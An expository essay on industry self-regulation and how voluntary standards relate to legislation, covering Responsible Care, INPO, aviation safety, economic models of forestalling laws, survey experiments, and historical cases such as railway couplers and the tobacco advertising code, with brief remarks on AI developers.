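The background threat of legislation works only if firms believe that government will act if they misbehave and hold back if they don't. They lose this reason to comply if the threat fades or if a law seems certain whatever they do. Even when the threat is credible, each firm can still gain by free riding, because a new statute would burden careful and careless firms alike. An agency that can already inspect or close individual plants doesn't have this problem, because it can act against the careless firm alone.

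### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that people living more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made participation in the programme a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

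The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals, and relations with neighbours. They described what a company should do but set no required results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could in practice have met it by using less office paper.

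Each company assessed its own progress every year in a report that its chief executive signed and no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had expelled none and had instead offered help to slow members. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the inequality above, q and L were therefore both small for members.

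Supporters hoped that informal pressures would be enough. Executives met often, so those whose companies lagged risked embarrassment in front of their peers. Members might also come to feel responsible for the surrounding community, or learn methods from one another that cut waste and saved money. King and Lenox tested whether these pressures worked without formal penalties.

They could do so only because federal law required factories to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were mostly large companies, and together they owned about a third of the facilities.

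King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a simple count of pounds emitted would have treated food colouring like phosgene, a chemical weapon. They based the weights on the smallest accidental spill that must be reported. This threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the former counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each narrow branch of the industry each year. A plant that emitted more than this had a positive score, and a cleaner one had a negative score. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and its improvement was the fall in its score from one year to the next.

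Members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other firms. They also polluted more than their size and products would predict, and worked in more polluting branches of the industry. A heavy polluter might join to use membership as cover for its pollution, or just as easily because it had the most to learn, so this result alone does not show why members joined.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second analysis relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that membership had not sped up improvement,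 but cautious about claiming that it had slowed it down.

The industry became much cleaner over the decade, with toxicity-weighted emissions falling by nearly 50%. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, the comparison understates the programme's benefit to the public, because the programme also made non-members cleaner. Members may also have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. The programme also covered transport and emergency planning, where members may have made more progress.

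Barnett and King studied what the industry gained from the programme, using data on 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000 and 92 accidents that injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared other firms' share prices over the next five days with the prices predicted from movements in the wider market.

| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same branch |
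|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

A company worth $1 billion that loses 1.1% of its value after another firm's accident loses $11 million. After 1989, accidents at member firms did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. But when another firm had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. Members had therefore paid for a public good that non-members received free.

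This makes it odd that so many firms joined. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) used ten years of data to compare two explanations, and found support for the view that firms take part to keep a generally useful programme alive, not to gain a benefit reserved for members. That fits the membership pattern, because a firm as large as DuPont gains or loses so much from changes in the industry's reputation that the programme may be worth its cost to the firm even if smaller firms contribute nothing.

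Barnett and King think Responsible Care worked mainly through communication. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and members helped each other respond quickly after accidents. But the researchers didn't measure communication directly, and their model explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices. They did check whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the result, and found that the time since the disaster did not. Investors might also have relaxed because they expected fewer accidents, but neither study tested whether members had fewer. Still, together the two studies suggest that the programme protected the industry's reputation without making its members clean up faster.

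The association later toughened Responsible Care. In 2002, after the emissions findings received new publicity, Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a management system had replaced the old codes and that a new, mandatory security programme included checks by outsiders. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described compliance and auditing as mandatory under Responsible Care. Barnett and King report that new leaders disciplined some lax members. King claims some of the credit in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), citing a federal report on the role of his research with Lenox.

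### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman said that an event at any plant could affect all the others, which made each operator "a hostage of each other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, takes its title from this remark.

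INPO does most of what Responsible Care originally did not. Every year or two, a team that includes experienced people on loan from other utilities visits each plant, watches the staff at work and examines how they run and maintain the reactor. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives learn how every plant did at a closed annual meeting. According to Rees, a poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of the peers whose opinion matters most to him and who know that his plant could ruin theirs.

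The public does not see INPO's ratings. Keeping them private weakens outside pressure, but it lets plant staff speak more freely to inspectors and keeps a bad report from setting off the public alarm that INPO exists to prevent. The system relies on the other executives to put pressure on a weak plant. If they preferred to leave each other alone, outsiders would struggle to find out.

A poor INPO rating can also raise a plant operator's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own, requires operators to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. This avoids two weaknesses of ordinary insurance. The insurer can use the findings of expert inspectors instead of judging a reactor from paperwork, and a company that leaves INPO to escape scrutiny would put its cover at risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes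 a similar arrangement for the largest AI developers, in which a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It argues that such an insurer would be unlikely to emerge unless government required developers to buy the cover.

The strongest penalty is closing a reactor, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can do and INPO cannot. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000, according to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Two referrals in about twenty years is very few, but the risk of a shutdown gives a utility good reason to listen to INPO before it makes another. The commission benefits too, since INPO's inspectors may learn things that plant staff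 would not volunteer to a government official.

Nuclear operators also had less reason to cheat. There were fewer of them than chemical companies, and government regulation limited the competition between them, so a utility that taught another how to run a pump more safely was unlikely to lose customers. A serious accident would also destroy the operator's own reactor, whereas much of the harm from a chemical plant's routine emissions falls on its neighbours.

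Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and staff gained years of experience, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. INPO has worked alongside the federal rules ever since, and no statute has taken over its role.

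### Airlines and their regulator

Airlines compete for passengers but still cooperate on safety, which suggests that such cooperation doesn't require an industry sheltered from competition. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is a voluntary group that includes all parts of the American aviation industry and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A change to cockpit equipment may create new problems for pilots, mechanics or air traffic controllers, so it helps if they all discuss the change before anyone makes it. *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, reports that the team reduced a fatality rate that had remained flat by more than 80% in less than ten years.

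That is a before-and-after figure, and aircraft and training may have improved during those years for other reasons. Airlines also have strong private reasons to prevent crashes, which kill their own passengers and crew and frighten away future customers. It is easier for a body to help competitors do what they already want to do than to get them to spend money protecting strangers.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) nevertheless say that industry bodies played a key part in improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. They draw four lessons from each industry for newer groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and they address some of their recommendations to national regulators as well as to the groups. They see voluntary work as a way to use companies' expertise.

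Working closely with a regulator has risks too. *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson and McCabe, 2008) describes a congressional investigation that began with complaints from FAA inspectors. It examined allegations that Southwest Airlines, with the FAA's complicity, had let at least 117 aircraft fly in breach of safety rules. If a regulator treats an airline as a partner whose goodwill it needs, its officials may become reluctant to use the powers that make a voluntary programme work. In this case, inspectors had to take their complaints outside their own agency.

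### Which conditions matter

King and Lenox suggest that voluntary standards may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no commercial interest in the result. These could be a government agency, an independent auditor, or the press and campaign groups. Their example is American film ratings, where the industry's trade association leaves decisions to an independent board. King later added that good programmes also have a forum where members can revise the rules as conditions change.

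The contrast between chemicals and nuclear power fits this account, but it fits several others as well.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked compliance | Each company checked itself | Teams that included staff from other utilities |
| Who saw the results | The association | Fellow chief executives |
| Strongest penalty in use | Peer pressure | Referral to a regulator, with one shutdown |
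| Insurance | No link to the programme reported | Depended on membership and ratings |
| Competition | Ordinary market competition | Limited by regulation |
| Main harm at issue | Pollution, mostly borne by others | Accidents that also ruin the operator |
| How researchers judged success | Emissions of members and non-members | A case study without non-members |

With this many differences and only two cases, nobody can tell which difference made INPO work better. The table is consistent with the view that outside penalties were decisive, and equally with the view that weak competition was. The two programmes were also evaluated in different ways, as the last row shows. Responsible Care might have looked successful in a case study of its meetings and plant tours, and INPO might have looked less successful in a strict comparison with non-members, had there been any non-members.

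The fall in aviation fatalities is some evidence against the claim that cooperation on safety requires a protected market, because airlines compete. But aviation and nuclear power both have an active regulator and accidents that hurt the firm responsible, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of those two features. Simpson and colleagues also chose these industries partly because industry bodies had been important to safety there, so the cases are useful for learning how such bodies succeed, but not how often they fail.

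Comparing many sites under one legal system gives better evidence on the regulator's role. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and tests which of those that committed to finding and reporting their own violations then improved their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had poor compliance records or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties.

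These results support the idea, from the INPO case, that an active regulator makes firms police themselves more seriously. They also suggest that regulators should use threats carefully, because a firm that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty may stop trying once the danger has passed, while one that volunteers under close general supervision may mean what it promises. The finding about firms with poor records is a problem for voluntary standards generally, since improvement by those firms would do the most good. But the study covered individual commitments to a government agency that already had laws to enforce, so its findings may not apply to an industry code on a subject that no law covers.

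The evidence is strongest that self-assessment fails, at least for pollution. In a large industry with good public data, companies that graded themselves and faced no formal penalty did not reduce their emissions faster than companies that had promised nothing. The case for outside inspection and penalties is plausible but rests on weaker comparisons. Responsible Care's reforms offer a better test than another industry would, because the program added outside checks while the products and most of the companies stayed the same. Repeating King and Lenox's comparison for the years after the reforms would show whether the checks made a difference, if researchers could account for new pollution laws and changes in membership.

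## How voluntary standards delay a law or prepare it

The threat of a law gives firms a reason to follow a voluntary standard, and it may also be why they wrote one. An industry that expects a law can accept mild limits now to avoid stricter ones later. Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American trade association for makers of home appliances, thought that the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". Economists have worked out that whether this tactic succeeds, and who gains from it, depends on how hard it is to get a law passed and whether anyone is ready to impose one.

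### Doing just enough

Winning a law takes time and money. People who want cleaner air have to learn what the factories emit, find one another, agree on a demand and lobby for it while the firms lobby against them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) shows that firms can prevent such a campaign by cleaning up just enough that the further improvement a law would bring is no longer worth campaigning for.

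Their model has three stages. First, firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Second, consumers see the cut and decide whether to pay for a campaign. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets any further cut. Third, the firms produce and sell their goods. Everyone anticipates the later stages when acting in the earlier ones.

A simplified example shows how much the firms must offer. Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 100 and a campaign for it would cost 30, for a net gain of 70. A voluntary cut worth 70 would not quite be enough to stop the campaign. If the public campaigned anyway, the government would demand less of firms that had already cleaned up, but the total benefit would still exceed 100. If each unit of voluntary cut adds 0.2 to that total, the firms need a cut x that satisfies x = 100 + 0.2x − 30, which gives 87.5.

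| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary cut needed to forestall it | What firms do | Public's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 112.5 | Fight the law | 90 |
| 20 | 100 | Cut voluntarily | 100 |
| 30 | 87.5 | Cut voluntarily | 87.5 |
| 60 | 50 | Cut voluntarily | 50 |
| 100 or more | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The first row assumes that lobbying would cost the firms less than 12.5 extra units of cleanup. In the second row, the firms cut as much as the law would have required but save the cost of lobbying. When a campaign is too expensive to be a threat, the firms do nothing.

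In the middle three rows, both sides do better than if they had fought. With a campaign cost of 30, the public gets 87.5 instead of 70, and the firms clean up less than the law would have required. Maxwell and colleagues prove that this holds more generally, as long as one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. They conclude that antitrust authorities should let firms coordinate voluntary cuts, and that governments should be careful about paying for consumer campaigns. In the first two rows, for example, lowering the cost of a campaign from 20 to 10 makes the firms fight, and the public's benefit falls from 100 to 90.

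This comparison favours voluntary standards because the alternative is a law that the public must win against opposition. Maxwell and his co-authors also show that such lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and that voluntary cuts may fall even further short. The public accepts the firms' offer because campaigning for a law would cost more than the extra benefit is worth. If a government were willing to pass a better law without an expensive campaign, the firms' offer would look much worse.

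The model also assumes that firms cannot reverse a voluntary cut. That is reasonable for a factory that has installed cleaner machinery, but less so for a company policy that the board can rewrite. If firms can drop a promise after the campaign ends, the promise is worth less to the public, and campaigners have more reason to keep campaigning.

Forestalling a law is also a public good for the industry, since a firm that cleans up pays the whole cost but every firm escapes the law. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms acting separately can still forestall a law, but only if campaigning for one is fairly expensive, so that small cuts in pollution are enough to prevent it. Each firm then makes its share of the cuts because it knows the law will pass otherwise.

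### A test with toxic chemicals

If firms restrain themselves to forestall laws, they should restrain themselves more where a law is more likely. In the 1998 version of their paper, Maxwell and colleagues tested this with 17 toxic chemicals whose release they described as unregulated. American factories cut their emissions of these chemicals by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The economists asked whether the states with the greatest threat of regulation had the lowest emissions per dollar of goods shipped by the seven main polluting industries.

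Nobody can observe the threat of a law directly, so the economists used a substitute, the share of each state's population that belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups. Members care about pollution and are already organised, which makes a campaign easier. But pollution may also affect membership, for example if environmentalists avoid dirty states. The economists therefore predicted membership from other facts about each state, including education and voting, and compared the predictions with emissions. States with higher predicted membership had significantly lower emissions per dollar.

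The method works only if education and voting affect emissions solely through membership. Well-educated states may also have newer, cleaner factories, and the comparison would then exaggerate the effect of the threat of a law. Membership is also an imperfect measure of that threat, because environmentalists can hurt a polluter by boycotting or embarrassing it even if no law is likely.

Publicity may explain part of the fall. King and Lenox's data come from reports required by a 1986 law, and the Environmental Protection Agency first published the figures in June 1989. The firms whose share prices fell most when the figures were published later cut their emissions more than others in their industries, according to research that Maxwell and his co-authors cite. Published figures make it easier to campaign for a law, but they also let investors and neighbours punish a firm without one. The cause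 is also unclear for a voluntary federal programme that began in 1991. Emissions of the 17 chemicals it covered fell 42% by 1994, compared with 22% for the other reported chemicals. The programme may have warned firms that a law was coming, or it may have worked through favourable publicity and technical help. The evidence fits the theory but does not rule out the other explanations.

### Why everyone waits

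In Maxwell's model, firms move first and the public responds once. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) let each side act at any time, so they can also study how long both sides wait before acting.

The simplest game, which Egorov and Harstad set out in full in a 2015 version, has one firm and one regulator. At any moment the firm can restrain itself or the regulator can impose a rule. Either step is final and ends the game. Self-restraint costs the firm c a year. A public rule costs it c + k, because the firm must also handle paperwork and inspections. The regulator gains s a year if the firm restrains itself, but only s − q under a public rule, because it must pay for enforcement. While both wait, neither gains nor pays anything.

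The firm and the regulator therefore both prefer self-restraint to a public rule. They disagree about doing nothing, which the firm likes best and the regulator likes least.

No pair of predictable plans is stable, because one side always wants to change its plan once it knows the other's. If the regulator is sure that the firm is about to restrain itself, the regulator waits, to save q. But if the firm is sure that the regulator will wait, the firm does nothing. If the firm instead expects a rule immediately, it restrains itself to avoid k, and the regulator no longer needs the rule. In the only stable outcome, each side acts at an unpredictable time, and is just likely enough to act that the other doesn't mind waiting.

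We can calculate how likely that is. Let r be the annual rate at which both sides discount the future. The regulator can have s − q a year now, or it can wait for the firm. If the firm acts at a rate of φ per year, waiting is worth sφ/(r + φ) a year, and the two options are equally good when

φ = r(s − q)/q.

The firm can pay c a year now, or wait and risk paying c + k later. If the regulator acts at a rate of γ per year, these options are equally good when

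γ = rc/k.

The average wait until one of them acts is 1/(φ + γ) years, and the chance that the regulator acts first is γ/(φ + γ).

Suppose r is 5%, self-restraint costs the firm $4 million a year (c), and the regulator values the restraint at $10 million a year (s).

| Regulator's extra cost of a public rule (q) | Firm's extra cost (k) | Firm's rate of acting, per year | Regulator's rate, per year | Average wait | Chance of a public rule |
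|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3 years 4 months | 33% |
| $4 million | $2 million | 0.075 | 0.10 | 5 years 9 months | 57% |
| $2 million | $4 million | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 years | 20% |

The second row looks odd, because doubling the regulator's costs makes it more likely that the regulator will impose the rule. The firm knows the regulator is reluctant to act, so it takes longer to restrain itself, and the regulator has to step in more often.

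If the firm had no credible way to restrain itself, the regulator would impose a rule at once, and the firm in the first row would pay $6 million a year. The possibility of self-restraint reduces that to the equivalent of $4 million a year. The regulator is no better off, because it loses as much from the delay as it hopes to save on enforcement. The people whom the rule would protect are worse off, because they receive only about 86% of the value they would have got from an immediate rule in the first row, and 78% in the second.

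So the possibility that firms will adopt a voluntary standard can delay a law before any of them has done so. But the model does not show how long a standard will last once adopted, because the game ends when the firm restrains itself. In reality, firms weaken their standards and governments replace them, so a regulator that accepts self-restraint may have to consider a law again later. The regulator in the model also cannot commit in advance to imposing a rule. If it could credibly promise to impose one on a fixed date, the firm would restrain itself just before then, and the delay would be no longer than the regulator chose.

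### When no regulator is active

Egorov and Harstad also replace the regulator with activists, who can boycott the firm but cannot impose a rule. The activists spend money and effort on a boycott, and the firm loses sales. Each side holds out, hoping the other will give up first. Egorov and Harstad assume that an endless boycott would hurt the firm more than restraining itself would, since otherwise the firm would never give in.

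When no regulator is active, the possibility of self-restraint helps the activists and harms the firm, the opposite of its effect when a regulator is active. The activists can win only if the firm restrains itself, so they would have no reason to boycott a firm that could not credibly do so. In 1995, for example, the environmental group Greenpeace campaigned to stop the oil company Shell from sinking an old storage platform, the Brent Spar. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%, and the company gave in after two months.

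Surprisingly, the model also predicts that boycotts succeed more often when activists care less about the issue. Activists who care deeply will keep going even if the firm is unlikely to give in, so in equilibrium the firm gives in less often. Egorov and Harstad attribute this result to the activists' inability to commit in advance to a long boycott. An organisation that can commit to one, perhaps by raising the money beforehand, might do better than the model predicts.

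When a firm, activists and a regulator are all present, a boycott no longer makes the firm restrain itself sooner. The firm responds to the regulator instead, and the activists keep up the boycott because a public rule is more likely during a boycott. Nestlé, for example, faced years of boycotts over its marketing of infant formula to mothers. According to Egorov and Harstad, these produced no credible voluntary action but led governments to intervene, and India effectively banned Nestlé's promotions in 2003.

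These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Egorov and Harstad note that their predictions match the greater activism and self-regulation in the United States and the greater public regulation in Europe. But the two places also differ in their courts, parties and business associations, so this is weak support. The model's more useful result is that a voluntary standard's value to the public depends on what would happen without it. The option of a voluntary standard tends to cause delay when a legislature is ready to act, but a voluntary standard may be the only restraint available when no law is in prospect.

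### Do voluntary measures reduce support for a law?

The models assume that voluntary action makes people less willing to seek a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on three groups that ask for environmental laws: voters, activists and government officials.

The questions covered six issues: bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may harm bees, plastic packaging, and wind turbines that kill birds. The basic version of each question described a possible law, gave an argument for it and an argument against it, and asked whether the government should adopt it. Other versions added a voluntary measure, either demanding or modest, that either all or half of the companies in the industry took part in.

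| Issue | Possible law | Demanding voluntary measure | Modest voluntary measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 40% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 20% |
| New cars | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 50 | At least 40 |
| Plastic food and drink packaging | Ban | At least 70% recycled content | At least 30% |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds might be at risk | 60% fewer bird deaths | 25% fewer |

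Malhotra and colleagues surveyed two groups of activists, the American public, and two samples of government officials. The first group of activists was 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, who completed the survey in late 2013. For the second, the researchers emailed 10,710 people who had signed an online petition about climate change, and 1,722 of them (16%) clicked through.

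Relatively modest voluntary measures made all three groups less likely to want the stricter law, even the activists, who join campaigns or sign petitions and might be expected to reject half-measures. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported seeing the effect only when nearly all companies joined.

A few companies that refuse to join can therefore undermine the tactic for the rest, which is one reason it should be easier in an industry with few firms. The experiments suggest that the public notices when some firms haven't joined, so the industry has a strong reason to get every firm to join. They also suggest that a single firm that wanted a law could help bring it about by refusing to join a weak code.

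The wording of the questions probably helped the companies. Each question about a measure that all companies adopted opened with a statement that companies sometimes do more than the government requires, and it raised no doubt that they would carry out the measure. People who hear about a real pledge also hear from critics, and they may remember pledges that companies broke. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a promise that people have little reason to doubt. They also measure opinions about possible laws, and an official's vote after months of lobbying may differ from their survey answer.

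Malhotra thinks the tactic extends beyond environmental issues. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), he suggests that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading after sharp price movements, may forestall a tax.

Dana and Nadler write in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that scholars have generally not asked whether private governance changes what voters want, and they name this research as a notable exception. In principle, corporate action could also raise support for a law. People may conclude that a problem is real when a company takes it seriously, and they have less reason to believe that a law would ruin the industry if the company solves the problem at a reasonable cost.

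A voluntary measure may reduce support for a law if companies do only part of what the law would require, but increase support if a company does all of it and so demonstrates that the law would work. In the experiments of Malhotra and his co-authors, the companies offered less than the law would require, such as 50 miles per gallon instead of 60, which gives people a reason to think that the law is no longer needed. If one carmaker had already reached 60, people would have learned that the law was feasible and that the other carmakers had no good excuse. The experiments included no such company, so they could not test whether this would increase support, but a new experiment could.

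### Voluntary standards as preparation for a law

A legislature that acts early may not know what to require. Wildeford argues that company policies and government pledges are steps towards law. His argument depends on what firms learn while the rules are still voluntary.

The camping-stove makers' code requires a valve that cuts off the gas when the flame dies. When they write the code, nobody may know how quickly a cheap valve can close, whether a gust of wind will trigger it by mistake, or how an inspector could test it. The makers learn these things over five years of making stoves and repairing faulty ones. A legislature that acted at the start might have demanded a valve that nobody could make, or allowed one too slow to prevent fires. Correcting a statute usually takes another vote, while a trade association can change its code at its next meeting.

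While the code is voluntary, engineers also learn to design the valve, laboratories learn to test it, and auditors learn which requirements manufacturers skimp on. If a statute follows, the government can hire some of these people and use their methods, so the phase-in can be shorter.

Firms that have already paid to comply may also want a law that makes their competitors do the same. Egorov and Harstad describe a model by Lyon and Salant in which activists pressure individual firms to reduce their emissions so that those firms will then lobby for regulation instead of against it.

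Maxwell and his co-authors predict the opposite. In their model, firms that have voluntarily cut pollution lobby harder against a law, because further cuts are more expensive than the first ones. The predictions differ because Maxwell's firms are identical and a law would make all of them go further, whereas Lyon and Salant's clean firm has rivals that have not yet caught up. A carmaker that has reached 50 miles per gallon has reason to support a law requiring 50 and to oppose one requiring 60. Voluntary standards may therefore make it easier to pass a law requiring what firms have already promised, but harder to pass a stricter one.

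The argument from learning has two problems. The first is that firms learn a lot from a voluntary standard, but the legislature learns only what they tell it. Most of the voluntary agreements in the European Commission's 1997 study did not require firms to report their monitoring results. A legislature that waits for evidence from such an agreement may still know very little years later.

Second, a legislature can often gain experience without leaving the rule voluntary. The American reporting law did not require factories to cut their toxic releases, but the data it produced let researchers study both the threat of regulation and the effects of Responsible Care. A government that doesn't yet know what to require could pass a similar reporting law, or try a rule in one region first. Its uncertainty is a good reason to leave some technical details out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have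 no statute.

### How to tell delay from preparation

When a law follows a voluntary standard, the standard may have delayed the law or prepared it. In Egorov and Harstad's game, the regulator may impose a rule after years of waiting for the firm to act, without anyone having learned anything in the meantime. A standard that no law ever replaces may have postponed a law that was needed, or made one unnecessary.

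The lobbying record is more informative. If a trade association promises a safety test and then opposes a bill that would require the same test, it probably wants to be free to stop testing. But a firm might accept the test and still object to heavy penalties or to a different form of the test in each state, so the clearest evidence would be the changes it asked for. A firm preparing for a law might ask for a more accurate test, while one trying to delay it would more likely ask for the test to stay optional.

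Researchers could also look at what firms do when the threat of a law fades, for example after a bill fails and an election removes its main supporters. Firms that adopted a standard to forestall the bill would have less reason to maintain it, so they might cut its budget, stop publishing results or relax the rules. Firms that adopted it to learn what works would have reason to continue, at least until the main technical questions were settled. The best test would be a change of government unrelated to the industry's conduct.

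The statute's contents also offer some evidence. Legislators may have used the standard's test results, or corrected weaknesses that it revealed. A statute that copies the standard proves less, because the industry may have designed a weak standard hoping the legislature would adopt it. Researchers would therefore have to compare the statute with earlier bills and with what engineers knew was possible at the time.

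If firms write voluntary standards where a law is most likely, countries or states with a standard may get laws sooner than those without one, even if the standards delayed the laws. Comparing the two groups could then make standards appear to speed up legislation. A fair comparison needs places that faced a similar threat of legislation, but where firms adopted a standard in only some of them for an unrelated reason, such as the presence of an established trade association that could organise one.

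## How long voluntary standards lasted before binding rules replaced them

Binding rules replaced voluntary standards for American railway couplers, cigarette advertising, electricity grids, offshore drilling and furniture, and for carbon dioxide emissions from European cars. The voluntary standards lasted between about five and 37 years. Because all six cases ended in a binding rule, they can't show how often voluntary standards are replaced, but they do show what happened just before the replacement. Some of the start and end dates used below are debatable.

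### Railway couplers

For much of the nineteenth century, American railway workers joined freight cars by standing between them and guiding an iron link and pin into place as the cars came together. Many lost fingers or hands or were killed. An automatic coupler locks when two cars bump, so nobody has to stand between them.

The Master Car Builders' Association was a society of the mid-level managers who designed, bought and repaired railway cars. According to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, its members had to expand their fleets on small budgets, and they raised the question of couplers at their meetings but put it off year after year. They began to study it seriously in 1885, and in 1887 they chose a design based on Eli Janney's patent. Vantuono's *Mechanical focus* traces the shape of today's American couplers to the association's 1888 design, so the standard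 could date from 1887 or 1888.

The standard was only a recommendation, and few railroads acted on it. A railroad that fitted new couplers paid the full cost, but its workers were still in danger whenever they joined its cars to another company's old ones. Employees also suffered most of the harm. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, notes that automatic couplers had already spread on passenger trains, where customers disliked the jolts, while freight workers saw little improvement. Railroads were paid to look after passengers, but managers thought employees were responsible for their own safety.

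No single crash led to the federal law, which followed laws in several states. Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers* reported that Massachusetts and Michigan already had coupler laws and that New York was about to require an approved coupler on new cars, while the association still preferred to wait for a better design. Lorenzo Coffin, a reformer widely dismissed as a crank, won a law in Iowa in 1890 and then took his campaign to Congress. The unions strongly supported safety legislation, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993), which also reproduces annual casualty figures for 1888 to 1892. If the 1888 figures count as the first good evidence that the voluntary approach had failed, the federal law came up to five years later.

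President Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act, formally U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, on 2 March 1893. The railroads had come to prefer one federal rule to a different law in each state, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022), a blog post that draws on the work of the historian Mark Aldrich. The act gave them until 1 January 1898 to comply. The government then postponed full enforcement until 1900 because railroads in a depression could not afford to withdraw the cars that lacked the required equipment, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety*.

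Railway work then became safer. According to government figures in *Safety Appliances in Coupling Cars*, a newspaper report of the time, coupling killed and injured a smaller share of the workers who did it than in 1893. Lawyers, Guns & Money puts the later fall in fatality rates at 63%. Other improvements may have contributed, but the mechanism is clear, because workers who do not step between the cars cannot be crushed there.

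### Cigarette advertising

On 11 January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Within a week the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, gave notice that it intended to require health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements (Klebe, 1979, *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*). That spring the nine major cigarette makers announced their own advertising code, which *Time* described as an attempt to head off or soften the FTC's controls.

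The code banned advertising aimed at people under 21 and any claim that cigarettes were good for health. According to EBSCO, Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, ran the code and could fine violators up to $100,000. It formally took effect on 1 January 1965. With every major maker taking part, an outside administrator and large fines, the code looked much stronger on paper than the chemical industry's Responsible Care did at the start.

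Richards, Tye and Fischer found in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* that cigarette makers quietly dismantled enforcement of their advertising code soon after adopting it, and regularly broke its main provisions in letter and spirit. Pontius's 1966 master's thesis on the code, *Decision and Aftermath*, had already concluded that the main thrust of cigarette advertising was unchanged. In 1967 the FTC told Congress that teenagers appeared to be the prime target of televised cigarette advertising, whether or not the companies intended it.

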